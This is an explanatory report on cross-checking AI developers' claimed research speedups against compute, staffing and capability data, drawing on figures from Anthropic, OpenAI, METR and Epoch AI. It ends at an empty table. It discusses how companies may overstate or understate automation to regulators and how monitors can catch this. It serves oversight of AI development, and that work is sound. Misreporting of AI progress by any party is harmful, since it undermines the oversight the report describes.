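# Cross-checking compute, staffing and progress data to detect misreported AI research speedups

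## What AI developers claim about research speedup, and what can be checked

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, increasingly use those models to write code, run experiments and analyze results in their own research. Several developers now publish figures on how much this helps. A claimed speedup is the factor by which a developer says AI has made its research faster, compared with a stated baseline such as the pace of an earlier year. Outsiders can rarely repeat the measurement. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and those releases are patchy. Auditors can still check whether a claimed speedup fits other facts about the company, such as its computing power, its staff and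 how fast its models improve.

### The published figures

Anthropic has published the most detail. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that line counts measure quantity over quality and that the 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026.

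On September 17, 2026, Anthropic added an index of research automation. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the main result, that Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. The index uses a scale proposed by the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. The levels in between include assistance, collaboration and AL4, where a model does most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Staff sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how people carry out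 the tasks and how far AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. In August, 26% of the work was at the "leads" level, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at collaboration or above, and none was at AL5.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made a claim of another sort. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* it said that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction. Its next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, toward which it reports "strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

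Some recent figures state a speedup directly. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's system cards (documents describing a model's tests and risks) put the acceleration at 1.5x or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and then at about 1.7x for Claude Haiku 5.5. The first detailed outside estimate, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked with Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall estimate was 2x, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's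 figure is higher than the 1.7x in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

### Shares, task results and rates

Most of these numbers are not speedups, and converting them into speedups requires further assumptions. For example, if the 26% is a share of working time, the tasks Claude leads now take people no time, and everything else takes as long as before, then the same staff would finish the same work in 74% of the time, a speedup of about 1.35x. The gain is larger if Claude also helps with the other tasks, and may be close to zero if all the work waits on a few decisions that only people can make. The share also depends on whether one counts tasks, hours or computing cost.

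The share of code written by AI has another weakness as a measure of research speedup, because AI makes it easy to do work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of software errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes raised Claude's share of the code but did not advance Anthropic's research by four years.

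The 52x figure measures how much faster a program runs, not how much faster a researcher works. The result does show skill, since Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x on the same test. But the test fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance, and choosing those is much of the work of research. OpenAI's "intern" claim describes a level of ability and includes no rate.

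Staff estimates of their own productivity look more like speedups, and they are high. The median estimate in a March 2026 poll at Anthropic was about 4x, and by October employees using the best internal model estimated around 12x on average. METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. For example, someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

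METR's 1.9x has the form of a speedup because it divides one rate of progress by another, but it covers progress from every cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, but it thought causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, about 80% according to Infobae, with much uncertainty. If the contributions simply add, a doubled pace is one unit of extra pace, AI supplies 0.8 of it, and the speedup due to AI is about 1.8x. Even that is not quite the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster overall AI progress runs than it would without AI assistance. Anthropic's staff already had AI tools in the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all could give a higher number. The true number could also be lower, because the index covers tasks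 that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement, and the baseline growth may have been unusually slow.

### What AI research uses and produces

Testing such claims requires some idea of what AI research involves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026), a paper led from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides the work into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. People and AI systems share this work, and nearly all of it needs compute, the processing that specialized chips perform.

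AI developers use compute for final training runs, experiments and inference, which means running a finished model. Final training runs produce the models a developer intends to release, and can take months of planning and dedicated hardware. Experiments are often much smaller runs that test whether an idea works before the developer commits a large run to it. Internal inference serves the developer's own staff and its research agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, while external inference serves customers. A company whose agents really do a large part of its research has to use chips for internal inference, and it cannot use those chips for anything else at the same time.

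AI research produces knowledge of how to build better models, which nobody can count directly. The usual stand-ins are capability scores, the results that models get on standard tests. A capability index combines many of these into one score per model. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR's 1.9x comes from Anthropic's own version of it. Another measure is efficiency. If this year's methods reach a given score with half of last year's compute, research has doubled efficiency at that level.

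### Cross-checks

A cross-check compares a claimed speedup with another figure that should agree with it. A bakery's output can be checked the same way. Suppose each loaf takes half a kilogram of flour, and the owner tells a prospective buyer that output has doubled from 1,000 loaves a day to 2,000. The miller's invoices should have risen from 500 kilograms a day to about 1,000. If they show 550, the claim may be too high, but the loaves may also have shrunk, or flour may be coming from a second mill, and the buyer can check for both. If the owner instead tells the tax office that output never rose, while the invoices show 1,000 kilograms, the owner may be understating output.

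A developer's own figures are weaker evidence because they are not independent, but outside figures can mislead too. Thezvi notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The faster trend appears only when unreleased models are included. An outsider checking a 1.9x claim against public scores alone might therefore have wrongly called it an overstatement.

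Overstatement means reporting a larger speedup than the developer's own evidence supports, and understatement means reporting a smaller one. If a developer accurately reports the result of a flawed survey, that is honest mismeasurement rather than either of these, even if the result is far from the true speedup.

Surveys and inconsistent baselines can both distort measurements of speedup. METR (2026), reviewing the research-automation section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that a staff survey cited there gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's June publication reports an eightfold rise in code against both 2021–2025 and 2024, but output per engineer was flat until 2024 and climbed during 2025, so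 the two baselines should differ. Rounding or a different kind of average could explain the matching figures, but readers cannot tell whether either does.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is closer to understatement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

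The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as Chan and colleagues quote it, sets a threshold at compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public sentence was true of the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it whether that estimate was 1.97 or 1.2, so "understatement" seems a fair, if mild, word for it.

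METR could say this because it saw both versions, along with headcount, training compute, lines of code, team surveys, spending on agent inference and scores for unreleased models. Anthropic then removed from the public version of METR's assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

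### Fourteen metrics, best used together

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues published the fullest list of figures that a cross-check could use. They proposed 14 metrics: five from experiments, such as tests of how well models do research tasks; two from staff surveys; three from monitoring daily operations; and four from the organization itself, such as its headcount and budget. The metrics were meant mainly to track automation and its effects on progress and oversight, and only secondarily to catch misreporting. Six of them bear directly on a claimed speedup.

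| Metric | What more automation should do to it | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | Less compute needed each year for the same score | Better data, larger training runs |
| Staff-reported productivity | Higher reported gains | Novelty, rising expectations of the tools |
| Researchers' time | Less time on direct research, more on prompting and reviewing AI | New company priorities |
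| Headcount | Fewer researchers for the same work | Funding cycles, the job market, changes of strategy |
| Distribution of compute | A shift toward internal inference | Efficiency breakthroughs, customer demand |
| Capital share (compute as a percentage of research spending) | A rise | Bigger training runs, chip prices, waste |

No single metric in the table is conclusive, and Chan and colleagues say that the metrics are most useful in combination. Internal inference may grow only because the company is growing, and automation is a less likely explanation if external inference has grown just as fast. A rising capital share could come from training or from inference, and the compute breakdown separates the two. Headcount is the least reliable of the six metrics. People can become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around them, so a developer may automate heavily and keep hiring.

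Chan and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, the degree of automation may not match the rate of progress. A developer could automate most tasks while one remaining human activity, such as setting the research direction, limits the pace. Automating that last activity might then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics, so a high automation figure and a low speedup can both be accurate. Second, the companies would collect most of the data themselves, which makes its accuracy hard to verify, and they might understate automation "for fear of government intervention". Chan and colleagues suggest that independent third parties corroborate the results, or that companies hire outside organizations to collect data using a common protocol.

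Having outsiders collect the data would make the individual figures more trustworthy, but it would not show how the figures should relate to each other. Each metric has an expected direction of change but no expected amount. An auditor who learns that internal inference has tripled still has to work out whether a 2x speedup would require it to triple. That takes a production function, a formula that gives research output from labor and compute.

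## How a speedup claim implies figures for labor, compute and progress

An auditor can work out what a claimed speedup requires from two inputs: the work of the staff and the computing power they have for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, combines them in one formula:

research output = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

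Serial labor acceleration is how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to achieve without AI what they now achieve with it. Experiment compute is the computing power used for experiments. Both are multiples of a starting level, so a company with no AI help and unchanged compute scores 1 × 1 = 1. The exponents set how strongly output responds to each input, so a 1% rise in labor speed raises output by about 0.55%. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that a company with staff working X times faster and X times the compute would make research progress X times faster.

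### Greenblatt's example

Suppose AI gives a company a 4x serial labor acceleration while its experiment compute stays the same. Research output rises to 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times its old level. This is a speedup in algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same training compute.

Models also improve because developers train them with more compute, and faster researchers do not make new chips arrive sooner. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Only the algorithmic part speeds up, so the progress multiplier, which is the new pace of overall progress divided by the old one, is (2/3 × 2.15) + (1/3 × 1) = 1.77. He rounds this to 1.75.

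The same steps work backward. If a developer claims that AI has doubled overall progress, algorithmic progress must be running 2.5 times faster, since (2/3 × 2.5) + 1/3 = 2. With unchanged compute, that requires a labor acceleration of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3x. A company with no help from AI could get the same doubling by increasing its experiment compute about 7.7-fold.

Greenblatt's formula compares a company that has AI with the same company, on the same chips, without it. A speedup measured against last year's pace probably also reflects chips added since then. Kwa (2026) of METR estimates that compute is growing about 3x a year, which by itself raises research output by 3^0.45, or about 1.6x. If a developer reports that algorithmic progress is 2.15 times faster than a year ago, and its experiment compute tripled in that year, the staff's part of the gain is only about 1.3x. That requires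 a labor acceleration of about 1.6x, far below the 4x the formula gives when compute is unchanged. However, removing all the compute growth overcorrects. New ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones, so some of the extra compute only keeps progress steady, an effect the formula leaves out.

### How wide the tolerance band has to be

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. He finds 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, but also the reverse, and the choice changes the answer a great deal.

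| Labor exponent | Algorithmic progress at 4x labor acceleration | Overall progress at 4x labor acceleration | Labor acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |

A tolerance band is the range around an expected value within which an auditor does not investigate a difference. For a claimed doubling of progress, the band for labor acceleration in the table runs from 3.7x to 21x. A company whose staff are effectively 5 times faster could make the claim and pass this check, and so could one whose staff are 20 times faster.

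The band still catches gross mismatches in both directions. The auditor can calculate the labor exponent that would connect a claimed progress multiplier P to a measured labor acceleration S as ln(1.5P − 0.5) / ln S. If P and S are both 2, the exponent is 1.3. Research would then speed up by more than the staff do, even with no extra compute, so the claim looks overstated. If a developer reports only 1.2x while its staff are effectively 12 times faster, the exponent is about 0.1, which suggests understatement or a bad estimate of S. But some doubtful figures still fall within the band. The October estimates by Anthropic's staff, around 12x, and the AI speedup of about 1.8x implied by METR's figures give an exponent of 0.32, just inside the band.

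The two-thirds weight on algorithms is another assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast algorithms improve. For pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, the estimates range from 1.5x a year at small scale to 3x, with 2.5x at frontier scale. The highest estimate for all methods together is 10x a year. Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year. If capability depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, algorithms account for about 38% of progress at 2.5x a year and 60% at 10x. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, doubling overall progress would then need a labor acceleration of about 10.5x in the first case and 5.9x in the second, compared with 5.3x under the two-thirds weight.

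A developer's accounts could narrow the range of exponents. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company chooses its inputs to minimize cost, each input's exponent equals its share of research spending. If another dollar of chips added more to research than another dollar of salaries, the company would move money into chips until the returns were equal. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. A labor exponent of one third would raise the acceleration needed for a doubling to about 16x.

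That estimate is old and mixes final training runs with research, so it is a weak basis for a test. A company can also misjudge its needs, and its spending then shows only what it believed about the value of each input. Salary spending reflects the value of hiring more people, which is lower than the value of making the same people faster, so the exponent on serial acceleration should be somewhat higher than the salary share.

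### Faster staff, more staff and the share of work

Greenblatt separates serial labor acceleration from parallel labor acceleration, which is the factor by which a company would have to grow its staff, without AI, to match what it achieves with AI. In a company with 100 researchers, 4x serial acceleration means each does four hours' work in one, while 4x parallel acceleration is equivalent to having 400 researchers of similar skill working at normal speed. The larger group has to divide up the work and keep everyone informed, and some people will try the same idea without knowing it. If a project has ten steps and each depends on the result of the one before, 400 people may finish it no sooner than 100.

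Economists quantify this loss with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a value below 1 means that doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. If the parameter were 0.7, twice the effort would give about 1.6 times the progress. A developer that reports running the equivalent of thousands of extra researchers is therefore describing a gain in parallel labor, and putting that number straight into Greenblatt's formula would give far too high a speedup.

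A third measure is how much slower last week's work would have gone without AI. It is usually high because it counts work that nobody would have done by hand, like the 800 software fixes at Anthropic. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as building a web interface for watching long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics as a single sanity check.

The share of work done by AI is even harder to convert into a speedup. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic found that its engineers and researchers used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a productivity gain of 50%, or 1.5x. The arithmetic that turned a 26% share into 1.35x would turn 60% into 2.5x, well above the reported 1.5x. Greenblatt similarly argues that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration.

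### The 4x survey at Anthropic

Greenblatt was responding to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners. Anthropic had asked its technical staff how much the model raised their productivity compared with using no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic said that it took the figure seriously, but that gains on individual tasks do not speed up research by the same factor, partly because testing promising ideas at scale takes compute. It estimated a progress multiplier below 2x and said that reaching 2x this way would need an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than it observed.

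Greenblatt's formula matches the first of these estimates, since a 4x uplift gives about 1.75x progress. It does not match the estimate that doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40x, because with his exponents 40x would make overall progress more than five times faster. For 40x to only double progress, the labor exponent would have to be about 0.25, or about 0.19 if Anthropic meant research progress alone. Both are below the lowest value Greenblatt considers plausible. He also notes that doubling progress would take an uplift of about 8x in the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

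One explanation is that the survey measured something other than serial acceleration, such as the speed of single tasks. Greenblatt allows that Anthropic may have meant only that progress would double when answers to this loosely worded survey reached 40x, and he would accept that claim if the company stated it. The card did not give the wording of the question or how long people spent answering. The dispute matters for an auditor because an inflated survey figure combined with too low an exponent can still give a plausible progress multiplier, so both errors could go unnoticed.

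Greenblatt estimated the serial labor acceleration at about 1.55x, and at about 1.75x for research engineering alone. He described the estimate as low-confidence and imprecise, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees' estimates were closer to 1.5x than to 4x. His formula converts the 1.55x and 4x figures for the same model into overall progress multipliers of about 1.2x and 1.75x, and only the higher one is near Anthropic's threshold of 2x.

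Other surveys cast doubt on the 4x. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI raised the value of their work, as opposed to its speed, and they estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of trials in which people felt faster than they were. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative in the 16-person survey behind its February risk report.

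Anthropic later gave more detail on the survey in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, but thezvi points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the extended survey was about Mythos, not the newer model. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 had no new survey figure. Anthropic cited internal measures, which it mostly kept private for competitive reasons, and said they were "well short" of a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. It also said the gains were mainly in engineering execution and less in research judgment. Outsiders could not check the measures or how Anthropic had converted them into a rate of progress.

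Kwa estimated the productivity gain from the amount of code merged rather than from how productive people feel. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day as before, and Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If AI helped only with coding, output per researcher rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. He lowered this to around 2.5x because some of the new code is wordier or less useful than the old. If AI-written code were 1.83 times as long as the old code needed to do the same thing, the estimate would fall to about 2x.

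Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and says that others at METR disagree and that nobody else has checked the mathematics. His figure falls between Greenblatt's 1.55x and the staff's 4x. Using Greenblatt's exponents, Kwa converts 2.8x into 1.77x faster research and says that doubling research output takes about 3.5x. Greenblatt's 5.3x is higher because he also counts training compute, which faster staff do not speed up. An auditor therefore needs to know which kind of progress a developer claims to have doubled before choosing between 3.5x and 5.3x.

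Cunningham and colleagues consider the survey's 4x figure "very likely to be an overestimate" and use it as an upper limit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when evidence of any speedup was inconclusive. A rise from 1x to 4x over those 16 points averages about 9% more research productivity per point. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or compute only if each point added more than 15%. Even the 4x figure is therefore too low to support a claim that such acceleration has begun, although they think the gain per point is rising.

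### Whether compute limits the gain from faster staff

Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in economics in which inputs multiply and each has a fixed exponent. It puts no ceiling on output as labor speeds up, so labor 1,000 times faster would still multiply output by about 45 on the same chips. Many researchers doubt that, because someone who thinks of experiments 1,000 times faster still has to run them. Similarly, a bakery with one oven can make more bread by hiring more bakers, but only until the oven is always full.

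A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows for this with one more number, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. With labor L and compute C it is:

research output = [0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can add, and at σ = 0 output cannot rise unless both inputs do. Above 1, they are substitutes. The table keeps compute fixed and uses Greenblatt's weights throughout.

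| σ | Algorithmic progress at 4x labor acceleration | Overall progress at 4x labor acceleration | Labor acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.7x | 1.5x | impossible |
| 0.8 | 2.0x | 1.7x | 6.4x |
| 1 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 2 | 2.4x | 1.9x | 4.2x |

At σ = 0.5, even infinitely fast staff could not raise overall progress above about 1.8x without more compute, so a developer could not achieve a 2x speedup from AI alone, whatever its staffing figures. The choice of formula hardly matters for small speedups. A labor acceleration of 1.55x gives algorithmic progress of 1.27x with Cobb-Douglas and 1.24x with σ = 0.5. Greenblatt thinks the truth is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for increases of less than about 30x.

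The main attempt to measure σ for AI developers, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), was inconclusive. It used changes in the relative prices of labor and compute to estimate how easily developers replace one with the other. The two were strong substitutes in the baseline model but strong complements, with σ near 0, in a second model that allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. The results differ because the models count compute differently. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the latest training run, a company with three times the chips and training runs three times as large can run no more experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu say that poor data on research compute and wages limited their analysis.

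Cunningham and colleagues call those results inconclusive and do not choose a formula. They think the formula's shape depends on how AI systems differ from human researchers, which nobody yet understands well. They list experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human judgment, inference compute and data. An auditor needs only one quantity from their work, how much research output rises when models improve, and a developer could measure that without knowing the full formula.

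Kwa's work on code suggests how records could narrow the range of plausible values for σ. He applied a CES function to the split between coding and all other research work. Code output had risen eightfold, which ruled out perfect complements because output could then have doubled at most. A σ of 0.3 would have meant that AI made coding about 114 times faster and that researchers now spent only 3.5% of their time on it, which he found implausible. He concluded that σ was at least 0.5 for that split, and that his estimate of about 2.8x hardly changed for any σ between 0.5 and 2. His result does not apply to compute and labor, but his method might. If compute and labor are complements, a developer whose staff have become much more productive should be spending a growing share of its research budget on experiments.

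Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the relationship directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest a cheaper option: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. Under Greenblatt's exponents, the first two answers should be about 1.5x and 1.4x, though the first should be somewhat lower because doubling the number of researchers helps less than doubling their speed. If managers answered that doubling either one alone would change almost nothing but doubling both would double progress, their answers would imply a σ near 0.

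## How much compute a developer has: declared figures against outside estimates

To separate AI's contribution from that of new chips, an auditor using Greenblatt's formula needs to know a developer's experiment compute and how much it has grown since the baseline. Developers rarely publish either number. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers Epoch AI's outside estimates of total computing capacity for five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

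The unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 runs at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These rates come from specification sheets, and two fleets with the same total may do different amounts of useful work. Epoch also counts every chip a developer has available, whether or not it is in use.

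### From gigawatts to chips

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity over time as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert those figures into numbers of chips.

The first step is to estimate how much power the computers draw. OpenAI's figures look rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, so each could be off by 50 megawatts (MW). That is small compared with 1,900 MW, but it is a quarter of the 2023 figure. A bigger uncertainty is whether OpenAI meant IT power, which chips, servers and networks use, or the power of the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch gives IT power a 90% chance. If OpenAI meant the whole facility, the true IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch prefers the IT power reading partly because the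 other implies just over a million H100-equivalents, which it finds surprisingly low. That is a judgment of plausibility, and an auditor could settle the point by asking OpenAI. Epoch also allows for a true figure between 10% below and 20% above the disclosed one. Its central estimate after these adjustments is 1,950 MW, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

Epoch next estimates OpenAI's chip mix, which OpenAI has not disclosed. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold that year, after allowing half a quarter to two quarters for installation. Epoch then weights each chip type by its power use. In Epoch's example, Nvidia sells a million H100s that use 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that use 1,000 watts each. The H100s account for 60% of the power, so if OpenAI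 added 100 MW that year, Epoch would count 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s.

Dividing the megawatts by the power per chip gives the number of chips. An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, and the newer GB200 draws 1,833 watts. Epoch adds about 14% for other IT equipment, though the true addition could be anywhere from nothing to 35%. With that addition, a megawatt can run about 690 H100s or 480 GB200s. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the 480 GB200s equal about 1,210 H100s. If OpenAI's 1,900 MW ran only H100s, it would have 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and if it ran only GB200s, 2.3 million. A declared power figure is therefore a loose check on compute unless the auditor also knows which chips are in use.

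Epoch combines the steps by repeatedly drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculating the total. The median is 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 90% of the results fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

### From the cloud bill to chips

The second route starts from what a developer pays cloud companies. The annual bill must be converted to a year-end rate of spending, because a growing company spends more in December than in January. Dividing that rate by the hourly price of one H100-equivalent and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the number of chips. Epoch uses this route for Anthropic in 2024, for which no power figure exists. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which suggests a rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. At about $1.95 an hour, that pays for 209,000 H100-equivalents.

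For OpenAI, reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025 gives an estimate of 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. This is within 6% of the estimate from the power route. The two estimates differ more for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) and power gives 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000). Epoch considers the two reasonably consistent because their intervals overlap, and it relies on the power route, which needs fewer assumptions.

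The 2024 gap matters more to an auditor than to someone who only wants the latest total, because it changes the estimate of growth. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 according to the power-based estimate and 3.2-fold according to the estimate based on cloud spending. If experiments kept the same share of compute, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 implies that the added compute alone raised research output about 2.0x and 1.7x, respectively. If OpenAI claimed that its algorithmic progress was 2.5 times faster than a year before, explaining the rest would require a labor acceleration of about 1.5x with the power figures or 2x with the spending figures.

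The close match for 2025 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both routes start from OpenAI's own numbers. OpenAI disclosed the power figure, and the spending figure comes from press reports about its finances. Audited accounts would be better evidence. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, relays leaked audited accounts for 2025 in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. That amount is near the $16.3 billion, but it leaves out other suppliers and may include payments for things other than compute.

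### The disagreement over Anthropic

Anthropic has not published its power capacity, and the available sources disagree about its size relative to OpenAI. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's. But in a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch bases its estimate on the memo but gives a wide range, 1.0 to 1.9 GW, because the number came from a rival. If OpenAI skewed the figure, it presumably understated Anthropic's capacity, since the memo was for investors. The gap between the spending and capacity ratios would then be even wider.

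Epoch suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, in which case its annual bill understates its December capacity. It may pay less for compute because it uses many Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Its chips may deliver less compute per megawatt than OpenAI's, or the power figure and the cloud bill may count different things.

Later financial data support the first two explanations. According to Inc. Russia, Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's share-sale prospectus that listed $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025. That is 8% above the figure Epoch used, so an inaccurate leak does not explain the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Subtracting the first-half figure from the 2025 total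 leaves $5 billion for the second half, more than twice as much as in the first.

If spending rose smoothly, Anthropic was paying about $13 billion a year by New Year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that its spending would reach $50 billion in 2026, which implies about $27 billion a year at the same point. Accounting for late growth therefore raises Anthropic's spending from 42% of OpenAI's to only about half. To match Epoch's compute estimates for both companies, Anthropic would also have to pay about 30% less than OpenAI for each H100-equivalent, which is plausible because it uses cheaper chips.

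Physical evidence also supports a figure near the memo's. Epoch estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. A second Amazon site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, may bring the combined total to as much as 700,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rents many Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere. Epoch's overall estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

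Accounting differences are harder to rule out. Cloud companies also sell access to both developers' models. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales and counts all the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, paid for none of it and counted 20%. If both used the same accounting, Anthropic's bill would be an even smaller fraction of OpenAI's. The compute behind cloud sales may have been about a tenth of Anthropic's total in 2025. Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models may have added about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This difference is becoming more important, since almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, as Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports. An auditor checking a research speedup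 should leave out any chips that the developer cannot move from serving customers to research.

### Which sources the developer does not control

The table gives Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, with the evidence that shapes each one most.

| Developer | Estimate | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
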